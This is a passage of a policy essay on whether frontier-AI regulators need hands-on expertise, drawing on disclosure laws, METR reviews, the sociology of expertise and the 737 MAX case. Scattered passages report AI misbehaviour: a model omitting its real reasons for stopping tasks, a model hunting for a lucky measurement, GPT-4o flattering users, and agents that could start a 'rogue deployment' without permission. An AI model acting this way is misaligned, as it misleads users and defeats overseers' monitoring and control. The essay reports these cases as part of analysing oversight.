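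These experts got quick feedback on whether their code worked, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Someone who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 / 0.8), which is almost 50% too high.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the tools dated from early 2025 and have since improved greatly. METR began a follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Its estimates pointed towards a speed-up, although the margins of error still included no effect. Many of the programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the cases where AI helped most. METR thought programmers were probably benefiting more than a year earlier, but it did not trust the new data to show how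 much. The follow-up doesn't settle whether people have become better at judging their own speed, which is what matters for surveys.

The February survey at Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect different jobs, and some probably reflects different ideas of what staff would have done without the model. In an earlier study of how its employees use Claude, Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool fixed small annoyances that people would normally have put off. An engineer who clears ten of these in an afternoon may well feel ten times as productive, even though nobody would have spent the afternoon on them without AI.

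Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as a measure of its overall pace. The Mythos Preview card explains that doubling each person's output would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of two. But if people using a model can't reliably tell how much faster it makes them, their views on how close it is to replacing them should also be treated with caution.

### Keeping score

A company can give its staff some of the feedback they lack by scoring their predictions. Before each round of tests, people who have used the new checkpoint would write down how likely they think it is to fail each test. A common scoring method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0. A tester who gives a 90% chance of failure scores 0.01 if the model fails and 0.81 if it passes. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every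 time, so a tester whose average stays well below that knows something about how the model will perform, even if she can't explain it.

A regulator could read fifty such predictions without meeting the person who made them. But the predictions would cover only questions that a test can answer soon, and staff might slant their forecasts if they knew a regulator would see them.

The company could test the survey question by giving a model and some new junior researchers the same week-long tasks, then asking senior staff to grade the results without knowing who produced them. This would be expensive, but being wrong about whether the model can automate research would be far worse.

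An impression that something is wrong also deserves more weight than an impression that all is well. Suppose a tester notices a certain kind of fault 30% of the time when it is present, and wrongly suspects it 5% of the time when it isn't. A complaint from her raises the odds that the fault exists sixfold (0.30 / 0.05), while the lack of one lowers them by only about a quarter (0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74). These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance exists whenever people miss most faults and seldom raise false alarms, which is likely for rare behaviour. OpenAI gave too little weight to a complaint about GPT-4o. Anthropic made the opposite mistake with its February survey, treating the absence of alarm among 16 people as its main evidence that a risk was very low.

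## What written disclosure can carry

A company's staff may know a great deal about a model, but a regulator mostly learns what the company writes down. Until recently, companies decided how much to write down. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to put certain information in writing. If such rules can make developers write down nearly everything that matters, premise 2 covers too little to justify sending anyone on site.

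### What the law now requires

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the California law for people who work at AI companies. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million each time it breaks that framework. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from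 using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the duty to publish risk assessments for models used internally. The state now receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the state has relied much more on trust than on verification. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found nothing in SB 53 or New York's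 RAISE Act that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate.

Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 closely tracks the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice sets out how a developer can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Companies that decline, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way.

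| Rules | In force | What the regulator receives about internal use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Confidential risk summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Confidential risk summaries, every three months | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Periodic risk summaries | Yearly independent audit, from January 2028 |
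| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Mainly a high-level description of safety processes, with detailed reports only for models placed on the market | Independent evaluators for most new models |

### What each duty could bring out

A law could simply require a company to disclose what it has recorded but keeps secret, such as its data mix. The state laws, however, mainly cover risks and safeguards rather than how a company builds its models. The EU Code goes a little further by calling for evaluators to be given adequate documentation, which may include information about training data and earlier test results.

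Writing a framework can make a team state some of its shared standards. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A team that has decided this case by case now has to agree on a rule. But the state can fine the company for breaking its framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the rule vague. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes how a company could retrain a model a little every day and treat each change as too small to report, even though the changes add up to a very different model.

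Incident reports are better at revealing things that nobody had noticed, because staff have to investigate before they can write one. The EU Code requires a root-cause analysis and an account of the chain of events. But these reports come after the damage, and many useful warnings never count as incidents. The amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, and deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count either. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users almost certainly would not have qualified.

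SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Employees who work on risk can go to the state's attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, and send them monthly updates on any investigation. These protections could bring out a fact that managers are keeping out of the company's documents. They are not much use to an engineer who thinks a checkpoint "feels off", because she can't yet name a specific danger.

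The summaries of internal risk will probably convey the least. *Internal Deployment Gaps* notes that the state laws require only summaries, not the underlying test data, methods or incident logs. For instance, a summary of Anthropic's February survey of 16 staff could have given the final count and omitted the five people who first answered differently.

An audit has the best chance of finding an unnoticed habit, such as testers restarting a stalled model and counting only the runs that got going. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements on auditors' access and on publishing the results. An auditor could find the restarts in a day by comparing the written procedure with what testers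 do, but would miss them by checking only that a procedure exists. Nobody will know which kind of audit Illinois will get until the first ones take place.

For skills such as reading a loss curve, a filing could provide at most the expert's track record, which no state law specifically requires.

### What companies could write but don't

The legal duties are new, so the best evidence of what companies choose to write is what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The drop exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made some questions stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example,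 published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies scored lowest on questions about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM earned all 34. It reported, for instance, that its model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training and related experiments. IBM's model was small and far from the frontier, so the company had less to lose by publishing this. Still, other companies can't claim that a question is impossible to answer in writing when IBM answered it in a sentence.

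Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the reasons recorded for each missing answer about Claude 4. For 23 of the 34 questions about how Anthropic built the model, the reason was that some or all of the information was proprietary. This included the size of the training data and the computing power used, which the index required to only one significant figure. The company withheld a few answers for other reasons, saying that its organisation chart changed too often to report reliably and might expose staff to security risks, and that each stage of training had too many objectives to list. In Collins's terms, all of this is relational knowledge.

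This is strong evidence that companies withhold a lot that they could write down, but it reveals little about how much they couldn't write down. Wan and colleagues chose questions that a company could answer in writing, so their index would not detect a skill or a shared standard. It also covers only public disclosure. A company could score zero and still tell a regulator everything in confidence, which would avoid most of the commercial harm that companies say they fear.

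Some of the gaps matter for safety. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used, including for experiments. That figure gives a rough idea of how much a company tried before arriving at the model it released, much as the number of failed runs would have helped anyone repeating the sapphire measurements. Only four companies tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Regulators could require companies to disclose all of this in writing, without any in-person visits.

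### The case against mandated disclosure

But more disclosure might not help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. Their examples include mortgage paperwork, surgical consent forms and the online terms people accept without reading.

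Disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it clearly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought that at least one of these steps almost always failed. Most people don't want to become experts on mortgages, and each new form leaves them less attention for the others. Simplifying the forms doesn't help much because the decisions themselves are complicated. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers usually require more, since this costs the government little and hardly anyone objects.

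Defenders of disclosure replied that it can work when it fits into a decision people are already making. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had argued this in *Full Disclosure* (2007), and a favourite example was the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have displayed since 1998. An early study credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, but Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found that a salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began probably explained the drop. A stronger reply came from the law professor Richard Craswell, who pointed out in 2013 that disclosure can push companies to improve what they sell, even if it does little to help customers choose among existing products.

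Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandated disclosure does not apply to AI regulators. A borrower reads mortgage papers once, under pressure, and has other things to do. A regulator reads safety reports as part of its job, and can hire specialists or ask for a clearer version. Craswell's point does apply, since a company that must report on the risks of its internal models has to get somebody to assess them.

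But two of their criticisms still apply. Documents accumulate, and a small office could soon receive long system cards, risk reports and quarterly summaries from half a dozen companies. Lawmakers also have to write the disclosure requirements years before anyone knows which facts will matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough by itself, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider would presumably agree. A regulator that learns something alarming also needs the power to act on it.

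### Asking questions

A regulator can get more out of a document by questioning the people who wrote it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and let METR read it without redactions. METR asked the company for specific assurances, followed up in writing and interviewed employees. In one case, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make it harder to reliably monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for signs of misbehavior.

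A longer report would probably not have fixed this, because its writers would have relied on the same misunderstanding. Suppose one engineer believes that the model was never rewarded for how its reasoning looked, and a colleague on another team knows of an environment where it was. Each could write an honest account of their own work. They would discover the contradiction when somebody asked the first engineer how she knows and she had to check. Two laboratories working on breast cells similarly found the difference in their methods by comparing what they did step by step.

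Questions also make it riskier to leave things out. A company might omit an awkward fact from a report and never be asked about it, but if somebody does ask directly, the company has to disclose the fact, refuse to answer or lie. The answers can be confidential. Anthropic told METR how much effective computing power had grown from one of its models to the next, but did not make the figure public.

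METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In its next big exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined models directly as well as asking about them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

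The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. If companies with bad news are more likely to leave, the report makes the industry look safer than it is.

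METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it writes that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator with legal powers could forbid companies to leave such an exercise and could see everything they redacted. But it might get more guarded answers, because employees tend to speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer, especially with a lawyer in the room.

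The main limit on questioning, with or without legal powers, is that the questioner has to know what to ask. *Internal Deployment Gaps* discusses a proposed federal law that would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials could use that power only if they already knew that a company had a model worth examining, and they would have few clues about a model used only inside the company. METR could ask about chains of thought because its staff already understood how training might spoil them. California seems to have recognised the problem, since someone who helped write the Carnegie report now works at the office that receives the summaries.

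An official can ask staff, "What should we have asked you?" That would bring out worries that staff already have but haven't put in a report. It wouldn't reveal the testers' habit of restarting stalled runs, because the testers don't know it is a problem.

The exchange between METR and Anthropic supports only a weak version of premise 2. The report did not convey something important, but METR learned it through written questions and interviews, without placing anyone inside the company.

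### Getting a machine to write down the rules

Asking experts questions is less useful when they can't explain their own judgment. They may give the wrong reasons, as subjects did in the electric-shock experiments Polanyi described. One alternative is to collect an expert's decisions and have a language model infer the rules behind them.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to put the tacit knowledge of expert mathematics tutors into writing. They used online conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide to responding from their answers. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract how the experts thought. It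 produced an eight-step guide.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them one of several guides or none, and asked each to reply to five pupils' mistakes. The final sample had 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews, the gap was 0.43, and with the guide GPT-4o had inferred from the conversations, it disappeared (−0.09). With a guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations, the gap was 0.48, so the experts' behaviour seems to have supplied something its general knowledge did not.

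The title claims rather more than the results show. The inferred guide clearly beat the interview guide only on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The second step in the inferred guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies that novices wrote with it began with something like "Good try". The interview guide also included encouragement, but as one option in a long list. So the experiment may mainly show that novices follow a short, concrete instruction better than a long list of options.

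The scoring is another reason for caution. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and with the inferred guide it scored about 0.7 points higher than the human experts. Either the guide made it a better tutor than the experts it learned from, or the scores measure something other than expertise. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (correlation 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54).

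The method is still promising for AI companies because it is easy to check. A company could give a model the loss curves from past training runs, along with its best engineer's predictions and the outcome of each run, and ask it to infer the rules she seems to follow. Anyone could then test those rules on runs not included in that data. If the rules predicted failures as well as she does, a regulator could use them even if they don't describe how she really thinks.

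Getting enough examples would be harder. In the tutoring study, guides based on one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results, and a company may have only a few failed frontier runs. Smaller runs are more common, but they may fail in different ways. The shared standard of "good enough" is probably a better place to start, since staff decide many times a year whether a checkpoint is fit to use and often argue about it in writing. Inferred rules could also reveal a standard that the company doesn't know it has, such as tolerating more failures when a release date is close.

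### Records that nobody reads

AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at AI companies, and they leave transcripts of what they did. A human engineer may skip some data after a jump in the loss and never log it. If an agent does the same, the transcript shows the command, the time and often a stated reason. Transcripts also record failed attempts, which people seldom write up, so much more of this kind of knowledge is now written down. For example, Anthropic could report Mythos Preview's search for a lucky measurement because the model had left a record of it.

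Transcripts are also incomplete. An agent may leave out its real reason for doing something, as Mythos 5 did in some cases when it stopped tasks early. People still choose what the agents work on, and may do so in conversations that aren't recorded. If staff expect a regulator to read the transcripts, they will probably discuss more of these choices off the record.

A record is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic had kept records of the 141,006 evaluation runs with unintended internet access, but for a long time nobody checked them. At ten minutes per run, one person working eight hours a day would need more than 2,900 days to read them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint about unread forms applies here on a much larger scale.

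Language models can do some of the reading. In 2025, Wan and colleagues built an agent on Claude 4 to search for what six companies had disclosed, while team members did the same search by hand. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 questions, and missed information that the team had found on 8. It was good at finding facts scattered across many pages, but worse at questions that required reading a few long documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a company's own model might be biased when it reads that company's records.

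If an official can search a million transcripts in an afternoon, it matters less whether her first question is the right one, because she has time to try fifty more. She couldn't do this under the current state laws, which require summaries, not the records themselves. A regulator would first need the right to have searches run, perhaps on the company's own computers to protect its secrets, and a rule on how long companies must keep the records. A search for restarted tests would then find the runs that made the failure rate look too low, but it would also find thousands of harmless restarts, and the official would have to know enough about testing to tell them apart.

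## How much expertise a regulator needs

An official who searches a company's transcripts for restarted tests still has to tell the restarts that matter from the harmless ones. According to premise 3, she needs some of what the company's staff know and cannot write down, though nobody expects her to be able to train the model herself. Whether premise 3 is right depends on how well someone has to know a craft to judge other people's work in it.

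### Passing as a physicist

Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is command of the field's language and judgment without the ability to do the work, and people acquire it by talking to practitioners for years. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), says they rank both above anything a person can learn from reading, even from the original research papers. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) lists peer review and review committees among the activities that depend on interactional expertise, and a regulator reading a company's safety argument does a similar job.

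Collins tested the idea on himself. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over meals. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. In the test, one physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them by email (Collins, 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

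He took a harder test in 2015, after several years of going to only about one meeting a year. It had eight questions, such as how a detector's sensitivity would change if its laser were ten times more powerful. Nine people answered them, and several groups of markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average score from gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from social scientists new to the subject |
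|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists scored Collins close to their own colleagues and well above scientists from other specialties who worked nearby. The second column of scores, from markers who didn't know the subject, may matter more to a regulator. Those markers gave everyone roughly the same score, so they could not have identified the people worth listening to.

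If judging takes only interactional expertise, a regulator's staff need not be able to train models, but they must spend long periods among people who train them. The evidence for this is thin. It comes largely from one unusually persistent sociologist, and a reviewer in Physics World points out that the test barred mathematical questions. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist has experience of handling data and getting equipment to work. Collins and Evans call such experience from another field "referred expertise".

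The neighbouring scientists scored low on a test of explaining things that specialists already knew, so their scores may not count against the reviewer. A referee has to find mistakes that the specialists missed, which neither test measured. Finding such mistakes is also a large part of an AI regulator's job. Somebody who has trained a small open model might be better at it than a fluent official who has only talked to engineers, so an agency would probably want both kinds of people.

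Long contact also teaches people whom to believe. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had been controversial, published a paper claiming new support for them. It looked respectable, and nearly twenty years later it passed the software that a large preprint server uses to screen submissions. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, none of them had read it. Weber had also written to his representatives in Congress in 1992 to say that the expensive detectors then being planned were a waste of money. The physicists knew how much weight to give his opinion, but a congressional aide could not have learned that from the letter.

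Collins concludes that outside decision-makers have to go by the opinion of mainstream scientific institutions. That advice is harder to follow with a frontier model, because most of the people who know it well work for the company that made it.

### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

Aviation regulators have had this problem for decades. Downer examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners, and argued in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) and the journal article *Trust and technology* (2010) that regulators cannot judge a complex aircraft from documents and tests alone. In his view, they lack "technical intimacy" with the aircraft, and would still lack it with unlimited money.

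One of his examples is a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit at low altitude, because they thought a faster bird would make the test harder. The FAA replied that the higher speed would make it easier, because of how the fan blade slices the bird. The pilots' association doubted this. Which speed is the harder test depends on how a particular blade breaks, which is also in dispute. The bird's speed is only one setting in one of many tests on one part of the aircraft.

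The FAA deals with this by deputising the manufacturer's engineers. These delegates usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, are paid by the manufacturer and work on the aircraft they assess. The FAA had about three delegates for each member of its certification staff in 1980, and 11 by 1992. Congress's auditors concluded in 1993 that the agency was delegating 90% to 95% of its regulatory activities. It delegated most where the technology was newest. An internal review in 1989 found that FAA staff had delegated nearly all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it.

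In Downer's view, this leaves the FAA to judge people. It can find out which engineers are careful, honest and respected by their colleagues, and rely on what they say about the aircraft. Other regulators do the same. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence said in a 1996 interview that a single organisation could contain teams fit for safety-critical work and "pockets that you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". Downer thought the FAA had what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Its staff could not design an airliner, but they talked to designers constantly and picked up the gossip. He expected that the FAA would probably notice if people who mattered had serious doubts about a design.

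Official reviews had mostly defended the arrangement by arguing that manufacturers also have an interest in safe aircraft. For example, after a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer found this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new design, and he doubted that this could leave its tolerance for risk entirely unaffected.

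If Downer is right, premise 3 holds in an altered form, in which the regulator needs to know the engineers more than it needs a feel for the machine. A company can't supply this knowledge in a filing, because its assurance that its engineers are trustworthy is weak evidence.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

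Some of Boeing's delegates had known about the danger, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew of the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a delegate asked inside Boeing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company kept the design.

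In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

So the FAA did not notice the doubts, although Downer had expected it to. One likely reason is that the delegates did not feel free to speak. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator that relies on trustworthy insiders also has to make sure they can be candid without being punished for it.

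But delegation may not have been the root of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel that included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, noted that most such authorities delegate. It found that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved. Its Boeing office had too few specialists, and some of them had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. The office also knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General likewise found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

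Most of what the FAA was missing could have gone into a short memo. It didn't know that the software had become more powerful, or that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. Boeing had recorded the simulator result in an internal document, which it had no duty to show the FAA. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasonably concluded that the law should require companies to disclose such results.

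However, a disclosure rule might not have been enough. Boeing's papers on MCAS were long and scattered, and none of those it submitted to the FAA evaluated the system as a whole. Someone had to piece the system together and ask what would happen if its one sensor failed. An experienced engineer who had never worked at Boeing could have asked that. Most of what such an engineer needed was on paper, so the case supports giving regulators skilled readers more clearly than it supports premise 3.

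Skilled staff also need managers who will listen to them. The committee reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing in several disputes, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

### Regulating without a feel for the technology

Perhaps a regulator can avoid most of these judgments by punishing bad outcomes, letting injured people sue, or checking that a company has a sensible process for managing risk. Governments regulate many things this way. A company knows more than any official about how to make its own product safe, so it can be more efficient to make the company pay for harm and let it work out how to prevent it. A court can hear expert witnesses after an accident, when everyone knows which part of the system to look at.

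Liability works less well when the harm could exceed the company's value. For example, a hypothetical company worth $500 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though spending up to $5 billion would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but then the insurer, instead of the regulator, would need the expertise to judge the risk.

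A regulator needs expertise to interpret even a terrible outcome. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond if the same malfunction recurred, and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came four months later. Judging what the first crash implied about later flights required understanding the software and how pilots behave under stress. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty after an incident with a model, and by then the company might already be using a different one.

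Auditing a company's risk process is the most promising of these options. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends certifying companies' processes and using continuous monitoring, because a test score applies to one model at one moment and the models change quickly. The 737 MAX gives some support to this approach. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments when it changed MCAS, and an auditor could have noticed this by comparing a list of design changes with a list of assessments, without knowing any aerodynamics.

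The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because no set of rules covers every way that complicated systems interact. Process rules also depend on technical judgments where they matter most. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. An auditor could have confirmed that Boeing had a procedure for classifying systems, but would have needed an engineer's help to tell that it had misclassified MCAS.

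An AI regulator could therefore use ordinary auditors for many checks, such as whether a company reported an incident on time or reassessed a model after retraining it. But it needs people who know how reassessments go wrong to judge whether one was done well.

### Hiring people who already know

Hiring from the companies is the quickest way to get such people, and it can work. The UK AI Security Institute evidently has staff who can see things a developer misses, since it caught the dubious refusals in Claude Opus 4.5.

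Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring experts. In the Lawfare article *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, 50 engineers would cost $50 million a year, before any spending on computing. Thomas observes that Congress does not pass laws allowing civil servants to earn that much. If Collins is right, though, lower-paid staff can do some of the work. An agency could employ a few engineers, along with officials who have sound judgment and enough time to learn the field's language, provided that the companies' staff will talk to them.

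Conflicts of interest are the other familiar objection. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have friends there, and an official who hopes to work there one day may go easy on it. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, reports mixed evidence. Some studies found that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness signals competence. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office.

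Both findings could be true. An ambitious official might spend years building a reputation for rigour and soften only when a job offer is close. In that case, an agency could take officials off decisions about a company as soon as they start discussing a job with it. Many governments instead impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the industry. Such rules discourage applicants, probably more in AI than elsewhere, because a specialist who sits out a year returns to a field that has moved on.

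The knowledge that former employees bring to a regulator also goes out of date. In the 2015 test, Collins marked the physicists down on a question about why to build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by the weather. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground were a bigger problem. He thought he could have fixed gaps like this with a short conversation.

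He found it much harder to keep up with the people. When the physicists made their first detection in September 2015, he went through the emails from the first two days and recognised only about 20 of the 45 senders. He reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could follow what the other senders wrote, but he couldn't tell how seriously to take it.

AI is changing faster than gravitational-wave physics did. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers was out of date within about a year. Buck Shlegeris estimates that insiders have a 2.5-month lead, which implies that an employee who left three months ago would, on average, have little useful information that a well-connected outsider lacked, except perhaps about alignment training.

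Skills should last longer than knowledge of a particular company's methods. An engineer who can tell from a plot that a training run is going wrong won't lose that ability in a few months, and she will still know what people tend to leave out of a report. A regulator should hire her for these skills and treat anything she says about her old employer's current methods as out of date.

Secondments, in which people move temporarily between a company and an agency, keep knowledge more up to date. Singapore sends civil servants into private companies and brings company staff into government. Canada has announced an exchange programme to bring 50 leaders from technology and other fields into its public service. The drawback is that people on short postings expect to return to their old employers. Von Knebel also warns that temporary arrangements can leave an agency more dependent on industry than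 before if it doesn't retain what the visitors taught it. An agency might do better to send its own staff to companies and have them return, since Collins's experience suggests they would need to keep up the contact anyway.

### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, several people in industry and government proposed a new kind of body that could pay market salaries. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas had suggested an equivalent for AI in April. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. A few days later, Claims Journal reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury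 Secretary Scott Bessent, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet seen the plan.

Under Google's proposal, companies would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts. Thomas thinks board members need sound judgment and skill at confronting companies more than scientific distinction, which is close to saying that interactional expertise is enough. He would leave the technical work to full-time staff loyal to the new body, and borrow engineers from the companies to help draft rules and keep everyone up to date.

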